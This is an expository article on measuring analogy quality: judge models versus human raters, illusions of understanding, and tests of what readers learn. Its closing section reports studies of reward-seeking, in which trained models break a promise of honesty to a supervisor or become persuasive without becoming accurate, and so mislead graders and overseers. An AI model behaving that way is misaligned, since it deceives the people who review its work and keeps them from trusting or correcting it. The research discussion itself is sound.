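Spearman's rho measures how similarly two raters order the same items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With *n* items and no ties,

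ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose a judge model ranks five analogies 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a person ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

A judge that scores every analogy one point higher than a person does has a rho of 1 but an alpha below 1. Rho is therefore better for picking the best analogy, and alpha is better for checking whether analogies reach a pass mark.

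### Sound pairings and sound mappings

Barakat and Kochmar asked 12 models to suggest familiar sources for analogies to scientific concepts. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the suggestions from 1 to 3 on coherence (whether the pairing made intuitive sense), mapping soundness (whether the parts could correspond), and explanatory power (whether the analogy would help a learner). Seven graduate students in AI and business then scored 45 pairings, three for each of 15 concepts, on the same criteria.

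| | Coherence | Mapping soundness | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average for the models' first suggestions | 2.46 | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Agreement among people (alpha) | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Judge's agreement with people (average rho) | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

All 12 models scored higher for coherence than for the other two criteria, so they were better at finding comparisons that sound right than ones whose parts correspond. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall average, 2.12, and the smallest Llama model had the lowest, 1.68. Picking the suggestion closest in meaning to the target, by a standard measure of word similarity, lowered the mapping score to 1.55. Having a language model choose by comparing the parts raised that score only to 1.88.

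Mapping soundness was the criterion on which people agreed least with each other and with the language model judge. This is unfortunate because it is also the criterion closest to explanatory content. The low agreement may be partly because judging a mapping requires knowledge of the subject. Five of the 15 concepts came from computer science, and the rater who agreed least with the language model judge was the one whose academic background differed most from the others'.

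The students also ranked the three sources for each concept by how useful they would be for learning. Alpha for these rankings was 0.48, higher than for any of the scores. The order implied by the judge's scores correlated with the individual students' rankings at between 0.13 and 0.71, with an average of about 0.50. That average was higher than for coherence or mapping soundness but no higher than for explanatory power.

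Agreement on rankings also depended on which analogies were being ranked. Barakat and Kochmar measured it for each concept with Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if there is no overall agreement. W was 1 for random forests, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. The choices were a voting committee, a jury and a tree, which has little in common with the method except the word "tree". W was 0.06 for the Industrial Revolution, where two of the three choices, "steam engine era" and "industrialization", are closer to synonyms than to analogies.

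No rater tested a prediction made from an analogy. The judge saw only the pairing, and the students saw the pairing with short descriptions of both subjects. Neither read an explanation written by a model. The judge's instructions reserve top marks for explanatory power for an analogy that a learner could use to predict or explain the target's behaviour, but the judge had to guess whether a learner could. One of their worked examples gives full marks to water in pipes as an analogy for an electric circuit because it leads to correct predictions. Yet the students whom Gentner and Gentner taught with water analogies often got parallel resistors wrong.

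### Why ANVIL's results look kinder

Noviello, Birillo and Migut (2026), in *ANVIL*, report much better scores. Their ANVIL system writes an analogy for a computer-science concept and animates it. Eleven university teachers rated nine of its analogies from 1 to 4, both for how well they covered the concept's properties and for the strength of the mapping. Most analogies had median scores of 3 or 4. GPT-5.2 then rated 50 analogies. With a 3 or 4 counted as a pass, 88 per cent passed for coverage and 92 per cent for mapping.

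The teachers mostly agreed that the analogies were adequate, but their alpha was at most 0.15, mainly because they rarely gave low scores. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 analogies good and give the same verdict on 84. They would agree on about 82 by chance, so alpha is only about 0.1. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.8 for the same verdicts. The teachers' AC1, calculated on passes and fails, was 0.77 for coverage and 0.71 for mapping.

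A judge that passes everything will agree with the teachers if nearly every analogy is adequate. Noviello and colleagues therefore added three plausible analogies that they had deliberately made incorrect. With these included, alpha between GPT-5.2 and the experts on pass/fail ratings was 1.00 for coverage and 0.81 for mapping. This was the right check, but three incorrect analogies are too few, because a judge that detects only 37 per cent of faulty analogies would still catch all three about one time in 20.

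Different pass marks explain only part of the gap between ANVIL's results and Barakat and Kochmar's. ANVIL's average mapping score, 3.55, is 85 per cent of the way up its scale, while Barakat and Kochmar's is 42 per cent of the way up theirs. ANVIL's task was easier because its instructions defined the concept and required a counterpart for every property in the definition. Barakat and Kochmar's models only had to name a source.

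ANVIL's scoring was also more lenient, because the mapping score averages over only the properties that the analogy covers. Suppose a concept has five properties, and an analogy handles three perfectly and leaves out two. Its mapping score is 4 out of 4. Its coverage score is (4 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 2.8, which rounds up to 3, so the analogy passes on both scores.

The choice of judge may also have helped. OpenAI made both the judge, GPT-5.2, and the model that wrote the analogies, GPT-4o. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge may miss errors that its whole model family tends to make. Nobody has measured how much this affected ANVIL.

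The teachers' comments were more informative than their scores. One animation compares a stack, a data structure in which a program can reach only the top item, to a pile of pancakes. Teachers pointed out that showing the whole pile at once hides this restriction. A viewer might wonder why a program needs a special operation to look at the top item. From this comment, the writer can see a wrong inference a viewer could draw and knows what to fix.

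### When people prefer a model's analogies

In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), six models completed 846 analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?". The researchers compared the models' answers with those people gave in an earlier study. For a large subset, about 390 participants rated on a seven-point scale how similar the two relations were.

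On average, people preferred the answers of all six models to human answers, and the difference was significant for five of the models. The differences were small, at most 0.18 points. They disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common human answer to each problem with each model's most common answer, and two of the models then scored slightly lower than the human answers.

People scored lower on average because their answers varied more. Their most common answer made up 64 per cent of responses, against 85 per cent for the models, and many of the rest were weak. If the most common answers from both groups deserved 5.5 and the others 5, people would average 5.32 and the models 5.43. The models' sampling settings also excluded their least likely words, which may have removed some weak answers. A teacher who thinks of several analogies and discards the poor ones would avoid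 much of this disadvantage.

A completion can fail to explain anything even if raters clearly prefer it. For "novice is to inexperience as child is to what?", raters preferred the models' answer, "immaturity", to people's most common answer, "youth". "Immaturity" preserves the relation better, but readers learn nothing new about children from it. Each of these analogies matches only one relation, so readers have no system of relations from which to derive a prediction.

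Raters also favoured the most obvious reading of a relation. For "diary is to person as biography is to what?", they preferred "author" to "subject", although a diary is both by and about a person. The same habit could lead raters of explanations to favour stock comparisons.

### Pairs for people, separate scores for models

People use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, one annotator gave the highest or lowest score to 10 per cent of items, and another did so for 81 per cent. Annotators agreed more when they compared items in pairs. *LENS* (2022) reports an agreement score (alpha) of 0.32 when people ranked simplified texts as well as rating them, compared with 0.23 for ordinary five-point ratings. Together with Barakat and Kochmar's rankings, these results are fairly good evidence for asking people which of two analogies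 is better.

The advantage isn't universal. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that side-by-side comparison raised agreement about the two best translation systems but had mixed effects for other pairs. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), ranking was more reliable than scoring for coherence but not for repetition. Most of the summaries had no repetition, and people who couldn't declare a tie had to rank some summaries above others that were equally good. An evaluator should allow ties but check whether some raters use them to avoid deciding.

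For judge models, by contrast, the evidence favours scoring answers separately over comparing them in pairs. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that adding irrelevant features that a judge model tends to favour reversed about 35 per cent of its choices between pairs but changed only 9 per cent of verdicts based on separate scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small OpenAI models kept picking winners between answers they scored almost equally, and often picked a different winner when asked again.

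This is consistent with Barakat and Kochmar's advice to use judge models for comparisons, because they derived their judge's ranking from scores it gave separately. An evaluator can do the same. If a judge must choose directly between two analogies, the evaluator should present them in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

### Hidden authors and deliberate faults

Raters should not know whether a person or a model wrote an analogy. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 language models judged literary passages written by AI more favourably when the researchers labelled them as human work. The effect persisted when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". However, *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect on ratings of short stories in a preregistered experiment. Neither study used analogies, but hiding the author is still worthwhile because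 it takes almost no effort.

The evidence for controlled negatives is more direct. To screen out careless raters, Liu and colleagues mixed five obviously poor analogies into each list of about 100. They excluded the 13 per cent of participants who did not give low ratings to more than half of these poor analogies.

Planting obvious faults in analogies identifies only the raters who aren't paying attention. To test whether raters notice missing content, an evaluator needs faults that don't make the writing worse, such as a mapping with two counterparts swapped, or an analogy that explains little but is just as long and polished. If raters score the sculptor analogy as highly as a corrected version of the rolling ball analogy, their scores are a poor measure of explanatory power.

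*MAWILE* (2026) describes a tool that tests judge models in a similar way, by making the material worse and checking whether the score falls. It also makes changes that shouldn't matter and checks whether the score stays the same. Detection of the damage varied by model and task, and the judges that detected more of it did not always give steadier scores after irrelevant changes. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the test for analogies instead of relying on a judge's results on other tasks.

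### Who should judge the mapping

Raters who don't know the target can't spot some faults. For instance, a rater needs to know some biology to object to SCAR's pairing of an engine's fuel with oxygen. Subject experts should therefore judge the mapping, and intended readers can judge whether the source is familiar.

A judge model is a doubtful substitute for experts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of answers to questions in their fields. Judge models agreed with the dietitians 68 per cent of the time and with the psychologists 64 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. Those models are old, so the figures may be out of date.

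The choice of human raters can matter even more than the choice of judge model. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others' scores, so they weren't answering at random. Their scores depended partly on which article was being summarised, but hardly at all on which system wrote the summary. Expertise may not be the only cause of the difference between the panels, because the experts saw one another's first scores before their second round.

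Raters could likewise be responding to how interesting the target is. An evaluator can check this by comparing how much scores vary among analogies for the same target with how much they vary across targets.

None of these studies had experts and lay people judge the same mappings, so the case for using expert judges rests on evidence from related tasks and on the kinds of error that only experts can see.

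### Validating a judge model

A judge model's ratings may match people's on an easy criterion but not on the one that matters. Before settling on their seven criteria, Bhavya and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of human raters on several others. The table gives alpha.

| Criterion | Among people | GPT-4 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a meaningful analogy? | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Is the mapping structurally consistent? | 0.60 | 0.23 |
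| Is it useful for explaining the concept? | 0.62 | 0.29 |

GPT-4 recognised meaningful analogies as well as people did, but was much worse than people at judging their structure or usefulness. The last two rows come from only two raters and 50 analogies, and GPT-4 is obsolete, but the pattern recurs elsewhere. *HypER* (2025) compared a language model's ratings of 15 research hypotheses with experts' ratings and found a correlation (rho) of 0.57 for clarity and −0.08 for feasibility.

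High agreement can also mean that the question was easy. Narayanan's crowdworkers agreed well on scores that were unrelated to the experts'. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.64 among 15 people who rated whether explanations contained a clear, developed analogy, and the judge's scores correlated with their average ratings at a rho of 0.66. But a third of the explanations came from models that were neither prompted nor steered towards an analogy, and these averaged 1.32 out of 5. Xu did not test whether the analogies helped anyone understand.

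A criterion's name also may not match what it measures. Shen and colleagues had a judge score the "structural depth" of analogies, but defined it as how insightful the mapping of objects is. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that judge models often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. A partial remedy for human raters, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), is to have them score each criterion in a separate task, which makes the scores less likely to rise and fall together. This costs more but should help keep a pleasant style from raising the mapping score.

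Using several judge models doesn't solve the problem if they all miss the same things. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three people rated how comprehensive some legal analyses were. The models agreed with one another far more than the people did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33).

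An evaluator should therefore report, for each criterion, how well the human raters agreed with each other and, separately, how well they agreed with the model judge. The report should also say who the raters were and how often they used each score, since ANVIL's alpha can't be interpreted without those frequencies. Finally, it should include how many of the controlled negatives the raters and the judge each detected.

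## Testing what readers learn from an analogy

An evaluator has to test readers to find out what they have learned from an analogy. Raters can only estimate whether it will help someone else understand the subject. Readers' own reports are also unreliable, because people are poor judges of their own understanding, and an analogy can make them more confident without teaching them anything.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

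Most people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how they measured it. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, including zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked and rated their understanding again.

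The second ratings were lower. In two of the studies, the illusion amounted to about half a standard deviation (a common measure of how much people differ). People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. One likely reason, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, is that people who understand something at the level they can observe assume they also understand the underlying mechanism. For example, someone who has often used a zip knows what it does and mistakes this for knowing how it works.

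Rozenblit and Keil also found that people were more overconfident about familiar devices and devices with visible parts. Writers choose the sources of their analogies for much the same qualities. A reader may therefore feel sure of a source they don't understand, as Gentner and Gentner's students didn't understand water, and carry that confidence over to the target.

Asking readers to write an explanation helps them notice gaps in their understanding, but their self-ratings afterwards are still a poor measure of what they know. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding, so the lower ratings may partly reflect general caution. Rozenblit and Keil found that participants became more confident again after reading an expert's explanation, sometimes more so than at the start, and took this as a sign that they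 had read and understood it. Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, in *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* (2025), suspect that the illusion had returned, because readers usually overestimate how well they have understood an explanation.

### Bare analogies in geology textbooks

Many textbook writers say that one thing is like another without explaining how the two correspond. Griffin and colleagues cite a 2024 conference poster by Poe and colleagues, who counted 874 analogies in seven widely used sets of introductory geology materials. Of these, 81 per cent lacked such a mapping.

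To test how such analogies affect readers' confidence, Griffin and colleagues recruited 61 students who had never taken a college geoscience course. The students read 37 statements of one or two sentences each. Half the students read, for example, that magma rises because it is less dense than solid rock. The other half also read that it does so "like oil rises above vinegar in salad dressing". All the students rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to understand a short text about each concept.

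The average rating was 2.96 without analogies and 3.45 with them, and none of the 37 statements had a lower average with its analogy. The analogies made the statements about nine words longer and also harder to read. Within each group, statements that were harder to read tended to get lower ratings, so the extra length can't explain the increase.

*Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding* (Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, suggests where the extra confidence comes from. Seventy-six students first rated how familiar they were with everyday things such as blankets and sponges, then rated how familiar they were with 28 geology concepts and how well they expected to understand them. Adding the analogies raised familiarity with the concepts from 2.03 to 2.90 and expected understanding from 2.62 to 3.24. Students who knew the everyday things better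 also expected to understand more geology, and this correlation was stronger with the analogies (0.53) than without them (0.25). This fits the idea that familiarity spreads from source to target, but with fewer than 40 students in each group, the difference between the correlations could be due to chance. Textbook writers had also misjudged how familiar some of their sources were. Most students gave the lowest possible familiarity rating to using a giant rasp and to adding ballast to a submarine.

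Neither result proves the students were wrong to be more confident, because nobody tested what they knew. They were predicting how well they would understand a text they had not yet read, and it is reasonable to expect a text with familiar comparisons to be easier.

Griffin and colleagues' second experiment did include a test. Fifty-four students read six textbook extracts of 900 to 1,100 words, which contained the same 37 statements with or without the analogies. After each extract, they predicted how many of five questions they would get right. At the end, they answered all the questions, which required inferences about geology and contained no reference to salad dressing or any other analogy source.

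This time the analogies had no overall effect on either the predictions or the scores. Both groups were overconfident, and on average students expected to get 1.19 more questions right out of five (24 percentage points) than they did. On one topic, weathering, overconfidence was 1.07 questions with the analogies and 0.23 without them, mainly because students who read the analogies scored lower. This is weak evidence of harm, because six independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time even if analogies made no difference.

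The analogies may have mattered less in the extracts because the sentences containing them made up only about a quarter of the text. Students had also read a full explanation by then, and may have judged their understanding more by that than by the mention of a familiar object. Griffin and colleagues suggest that skimming a textbook for key sentences is closer to what students did in the first experiment, but they did not test this. The two groups' predictions were almost identical, so an effect as large as the first experiment's is unlikely, though a smaller one could easily go unnoticed among 54 students.

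### Which readers analogies mislead

Readers' average confidence can stay the same while they become worse at telling which topics they have understood. Suppose a reader predicts scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on five topics and then gets 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The predictions average 3 and the scores average 2.8, so the reader is only slightly overconfident on average. But the correlation between predictions and scores is −0.94, and a reader who trusted these predictions would revise the topics they understood best.

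This correlation, called relative accuracy, is typically about 0.27 for science texts. *When Analogies Harm* (Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018) measured it for texts with and without analogies. The researchers explained their analogies at greater length than most textbooks do, adding an average of 188 words to texts of about 550. The weather text, for example, used air rushing out of a balloon and pushing away a sheet of paper to explain how pressure differences cause winds that drag the surface of the sea along.

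After the tests, students described how they had made their predictions. Nearly two-thirds had relied on superficial signs, such as how interesting the text was or how much of it they thought they would remember. The others had considered, for instance, whether they could explain the main ideas. The table shows the average relative accuracy of each group.

| Basis of prediction | Without analogies | With analogies |
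|---|---|---|
| First experiment (83 students): superficial signs | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| First experiment: own grasp of the ideas | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Second experiment (98 students): superficial signs | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Second experiment: own grasp of the ideas | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Readers who relied on superficial signs tended to do worst on the analogy texts they thought they had understood best. Wiley and colleagues suggest that these readers responded to how familiar or interesting each comparison was, which varied from text to text. This would explain why the analogies made their predictions less accurate but no higher on average.

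In the first experiment, the analogies did not improve test scores. For the second, Wiley and colleagues dropped the text comparing the atom with the solar system, because its analogy was the only one that did not seem to have helped. They also spread the other analogies through the texts instead of putting them at the beginning, and gave students a practice test. Students then averaged about 2.6 out of five with analogies and 2.2 without. Readers who relied on superficial signs still misjudged which topics they had understood, so an analogy can teach people something and also mislead them about what they have learned.

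Students in these two experiments chose their own ways of judging, and those who tested their understanding may have differed from the rest in other respects. A third experiment therefore randomly assigned 100 students to one of two instructions. One group considered whether they could explain the process to a friend, and the other considered how easy, interesting and familiar the text seemed. Relative accuracy was 0.34 in the first group and 0.06 in the second. The first group also did better on two other measures of accuracy, but those differences were not significant. All the texts contained analogies, so the first instruction might have helped just as much without them.

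Wiley and colleagues also describe a 2016 study of how readers learn about El Niño, a change in the Pacific climate. Students with weak spatial skills understood it better when the text used an analogy throughout, while those with strong spatial skills did better with no analogy. Averaging the results over all readers would hide both effects.

When people see only a sentence or two about a concept, a bare comparison makes them expect to understand it better. Once they have read a full text, neither bare nor explained analogies have consistently raised their confidence, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that analogies make people overconfident. The explained analogies in Wiley and colleagues' second experiment improved learning, while the bare ones in the geology extracts did not. This is some reason to include a mapping, though no single experiment compared the two kinds of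 analogy.

### Analogies written by GPT-4o

In those studies, people had written the analogies. *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested analogies from GPT-4o at a Chinese high school. The model first wrote three analogies for each of ten concepts from physics and biology, and three of the researchers checked them for errors. Only 16 of the 30 analogies were correct.

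| Error | Share of the 30 analogies |
|---|---|
| Something in the analogy behaves in an impossible way | 27% |
| The analogy does not match the concept | 23% |
| One object has two different roles | 23% |
| The text contradicts itself | 3% |

Some analogies contained more than one error. Shao and colleagues added instructions to the prompt to avoid each type of error, but the new analogies were no more accurate. They then had GPT-4o choose the best of its three analogies for each concept. The five it chose for biology were all sound. Of the five for physics, three were wrong, one was correct but depended on imaginary objects, and one was an example rather than an analogy.

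Shao and colleagues tested two sound analogies for biological concepts (the immune response and blood sugar regulation), the imaginary one for wave–particle duality, and a wrong one for nuclear fission and fusion. They randomly gave 49 students either textbook explanations of these concepts or the same explanations preceded by the analogies. The students kept these materials while they answered 20 multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. After the researchers excluded incomplete papers, 44 remained, 22 from each group.

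Students with the analogies scored significantly higher in biology (p = 0.042) but not in physics, although they were significantly more confident in both subjects. Among the four concepts, the link between having an analogy and being confident was strongest for wave–particle duality, where the analogy had no significant effect on accuracy. Within each group, confidence was only weakly correlated with accuracy (at most 0.2 for any concept).

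Shao and colleagues think biology suits analogies better because its concepts are more concrete. But the students received sound everyday analogies only in biology, so the quality of the analogies could explain the result equally well. The physics questions were also easier, which left less room for improvement. The gain in biology was barely significant, and the researchers made many comparisons, so another study would need to confirm it.

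One wrong answer is more informative than these averages. On a question about the immune response, students with the analogy scored 27 percentage points lower, a difference of about six students. Some of them apparently believed that plasma cells recognise antigens, the substances that provoke an immune response. According to the textbook, antigen-presenting cells such as B cells recognise antigens, and plasma cells release antibodies to eliminate them. The analogy compared the body to a city with a security system. It included how antigens are eliminated but left out how they are recognised. Two of the four students interviewed from this group said they read the analogy first and did not go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear.

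The researchers had found no error in this analogy, but it left something out, and readers filled the gap with the only cell they had been reading about. GPT-4o is now obsolete, and current models probably make fewer outright errors, but a correct analogy can still omit something readers need.

### What teachers did with the model's analogies

Shao and colleagues also followed a physics teacher and a biology teacher for a week. Each taught one class of 25 with GPT-4o's analogies and another class of 25 without them. The physics teacher used only two of the four analogies offered, and the biology teacher used only four of nine.

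Checking a mapping would also lead to some of their changes. The biology teacher accepted a conveyor belt as an analogy for proteins that transport things but rejected a high-speed lift for proteins that speed up reactions, because a lift also transports things and students might confuse the two functions. The physics teacher replaced jigsaw pieces with screen pixels because students see screens more often. The biology teacher also disliked comparing joining amino acids to mixing building materials, but it led the teacher to a better analogy, knocking down the walls between classrooms.

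Both teachers thought the classes with analogies did better. The physics teacher reported a lead of nearly 20 per cent on a ten-question homework assignment, mainly because the other class had confused average velocity with velocity at an instant. The analogy had compared these to a film and a snapshot. The biology teacher saw no clear difference on simpler topics. These reports are encouraging but not strong evidence, because the teachers knew which class had the analogies and the researchers did not test the students themselves. The gain, if real, may not carry over to students who get analogies directly from a chatbot, because the teachers had chosen and edited the ones they used.

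### When students write their own analogies

Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues (2025) studied a larger group in *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics*, but they did not measure learning. They analysed responses from 839 university students in spring 2024. The students had to explain the Morse potential, a curve that shows how the energy of two atoms depends on the distance between them. The energy is lowest at one distance, rises steeply if the atoms move closer together, and rises and then levels off if they move apart.

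When Sirnoorkar and colleagues asked students to explain the curve to a seven- or eight-year-old, 323 used an analogy. An AI given the same task used one in 806 cases. But when the researchers asked the students to explain the curve in terms of an interest of their own, 805 produced an analogy, so most could write one when asked.

A higher count doesn't mean better explanations. One AI answer described two friends playing tug-of-war who are happiest a certain distance apart. Nothing in the game explains why the energy should climb steeply on one side of that distance and level off on the other. A student wrote about friends who annoy each other when always together, miss each other when apart, and gradually lose touch after years of separation. That comparison at least gives a reason for the pull to fade at long distances.

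Writing an analogy can also reveal what its author has misunderstood. Another student compared the curve to the plot of a story and put the climax at "the very top of the curve", where the energy is highest, but the special point on the curve is the bottom. A teacher who reads this knows what to correct. Some students noticed such gaps themselves, and one wrote that the task was hard because "I really don't have a good enough grasp of the subject". Having readers write their own analogies is useful for diagnosing misunderstandings, but it doesn't measure what someone else's analogy taught them.

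### Remembering things the text never said

An analogy can also change what readers believe they have read. In four experiments in *Representational Change and Analogy* (Blanchette and Dunbar, 2002), people read about a target and then about a possible source. Later they were shown a list of sentences and asked which had appeared in the description of the target. The list included sentences from the description, new sentences, and inferences that the analogy supported but the description had never stated. People wrongly recognised these inferences as sentences they had read.

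The effect appeared after different delays, with an unfamiliar target, and when source and target had little surface similarity. Reading times suggested that people drew the inferences while reading about the source. This supports Gentner and Gentner's view that people reason with analogies and don't merely borrow words from them.

It also means that readers can forget that a candidate inference is unconfirmed. A reader who infers from the bathtub analogy that carbon dioxide levels should fall quickly once emissions stop may later remember the author saying so, and would then have no reason to check it. Stating an analogy's limits beside it may help, because readers seem to draw the inferences straight away, but Blanchette and Dunbar did not test this.

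### A test for readers

An evaluator can combine these methods in a single trial. The evaluator first assigns readers at random to either an explanation with the analogy or a plain one of the same length. Assigning individuals is better than assigning whole classes, which may already differ or have different teachers. If the evaluator wants to know whether adding an analogy to an existing text is worthwhile, a third group should read that text unchanged.

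After reading but before seeing any questions, readers predict how many they will get right. This measures how well they think they understand on the same scale as their score, so the evaluator can subtract one from the other. With five or more topics, the evaluator can also calculate relative accuracy.

The questions matter most. They should be about the target and make sense to someone who has never seen the analogy. For a text that compares carbon dioxide in the air to water in a bath, they might include these:

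| Purpose | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | What removes carbon dioxide from the air? | Plants and the oceans, if the text said so |
| Inference the analogy supports | Emissions stop growing but still exceed removal. What happens to the level? | It keeps rising |
| Inference in a new situation | Emissions stay the same but forests absorb less. What happens to the level? | It rises faster |
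| Point where the analogy fails | Emissions stop completely. Will the level be back to normal within a year? | No, it takes far longer |
| False memory | Did the text say that the level would return to normal soon after emissions stopped? | No |

Memory questions show only whether people read the text. Wiley and colleagues' weather test includes a good example of an inference question. Participants read that air moves from high pressure to low, that pressure in the Pacific is usually lower in the west, and that the wind pushes warm water westwards. They then have to say where the warm water will collect. The right answer is "in areas of low air pressure". The text doesn't state this, so readers have to connect several facts.

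Wiley and colleagues also designed their tests so that the average score on each topic would be between two and three out of five, which leaves room for an analogy to raise or lower it. In Shao and colleagues' test, every student answered the same two questions correctly, so those questions could not show a difference between the groups. Trying the questions on a few people first would help an evaluator find ones that are too easy. If readers give probabilities instead of choosing one answer, the evaluator can also calculate prediction gain.

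Questions about where the analogy fails need a separate score from questions about the inferences it supports. Suppose readers of the plain text get half of each kind right, while readers of the analogy get 70 per cent of the questions about supported inferences right and 30 per cent of those about its limits. If the test has equal numbers of each, both groups score 50 per cent overall, which hides the fact that readers learned something true and something false from the analogy. The writer should keep the analogy, add a warning about its limits and test it again on new readers.

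If both scores stay the same and only the predictions rise, the analogy has made readers more confident without teaching them anything the test could detect. We would expect this from a hollow analogy, but a small trial can also give this result if it misses a real gain. Gaviria and Corredor cite a calculation that a study needs about 64 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With 22 per group, as in Shao and colleagues' test, the chance is less than 40 per cent.

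A writer who can find only a few readers should pay more attention to their wrong answers than to their average score. Six students' answers about plasma cells were enough to suggest that the comparison with a city needed lookouts who recognise the intruders, as well as guards who deal with them.

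## Reviewing AI work that argues by analogy

An overseer, meaning a person or system that must approve or reject an AI's work, often has to judge an analogy about a subject they can't check themselves, without a writer's chance to test it on readers and revise it. Suppose a company asks an AI system to protect its customer database. The system builds a filter to block intruders, trains it on weakened versions of last year's attacks, and reports that it is ready: "The training works like a vaccine. Exposure to a weak form of an attack protects against the full-strength form." The manager who has to approve the filter knows what a vaccine does but not how such filters fail.

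Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem. The familiar method of looking for signs of care in the writing helps little with chatbots because they can produce polished prose very easily.

### When an analogy carries the argument

The manager can delete the analogy and see whether the conclusion still follows. Here, that leaves "We trained the filter on weakened attacks, so it will stop full-strength ones", with no reason to support the conclusion. A vaccine works because the weakened germ and the live one share features that the immune system recognises. The report doesn't show whether weak and strong attacks share the features that the filter detects.

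If the report had added that the filter blocked 490 of 500 full-strength attacks in a test, that result would support the conclusion without the vaccine analogy. The manager could then ignore the analogy, unless it implied something the test didn't cover, such as protection lasting for years.

An argument with otherwise good evidence can also rely on an analogy for a single step. For example, the system may have run its test on a copy of the database and written that the copy is "like a wind tunnel" for the real one. All 500 results then depend on that comparison, so the manager should try deleting any analogy from each step, not just from the conclusion.

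A machine-checked proof does not depend on any analogy in the accompanying text, because a proof checker is a program that confirms only that each step follows from the ones before. The overseer still has to ask whether the theorem is about the right thing. For example, a proof that a filter blocks every message of a certain form doesn't show that real attacks have that form, and a writer may offer an analogy instead of evidence that they do.

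### How training could favour hollow analogies

Training rewards answers that graders approve of, so it could favour analogies that explain nothing if they make an answer seem clear to graders. Reviewers who also find the answer clear may then check it less. The closest studies don't test analogies separately from other features of an answer, so they support parts of this account but don't confirm it.

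The evidence that training can teach models to please graders is fairly strong. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

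The researchers then gave the copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

Another test by Højmark and colleagues is more relevant to analogies because it involved style. The documents described a grader's preferences on matters such as double quotation marks in computer code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models leaned more towards the grader's preferred style as training went on. A model that believed graders like vivid comparisons might similarly supply them, but the researchers did not test explanations written for people.

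A model can also learn what graders reward without having any belief about them. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. Similarly, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them less accurate on tasks such as medical advice. In follow-up experiments, they traced the drop to the warmth itself.

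Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises a study in which people rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. That comparison alone can't show whether eloquence made up for the errors or people failed to notice them, but in either case the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy.

A study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar similarly found that people trusted a chatbot more if it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The conversational manner seemed to weaken their usual suspicion of machines.

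The account's weakest claim is that hollow analogies in particular win approval. Bare comparisons made students expect to understand short statements about geology better, but had no such effect with full textbook extracts. Nobody graded answers in those experiments, and none of the studies of training included a count of analogies before and after training. An experimenter could fill the gap by giving graders the same answers with a hollow analogy, with a sound one and with none.

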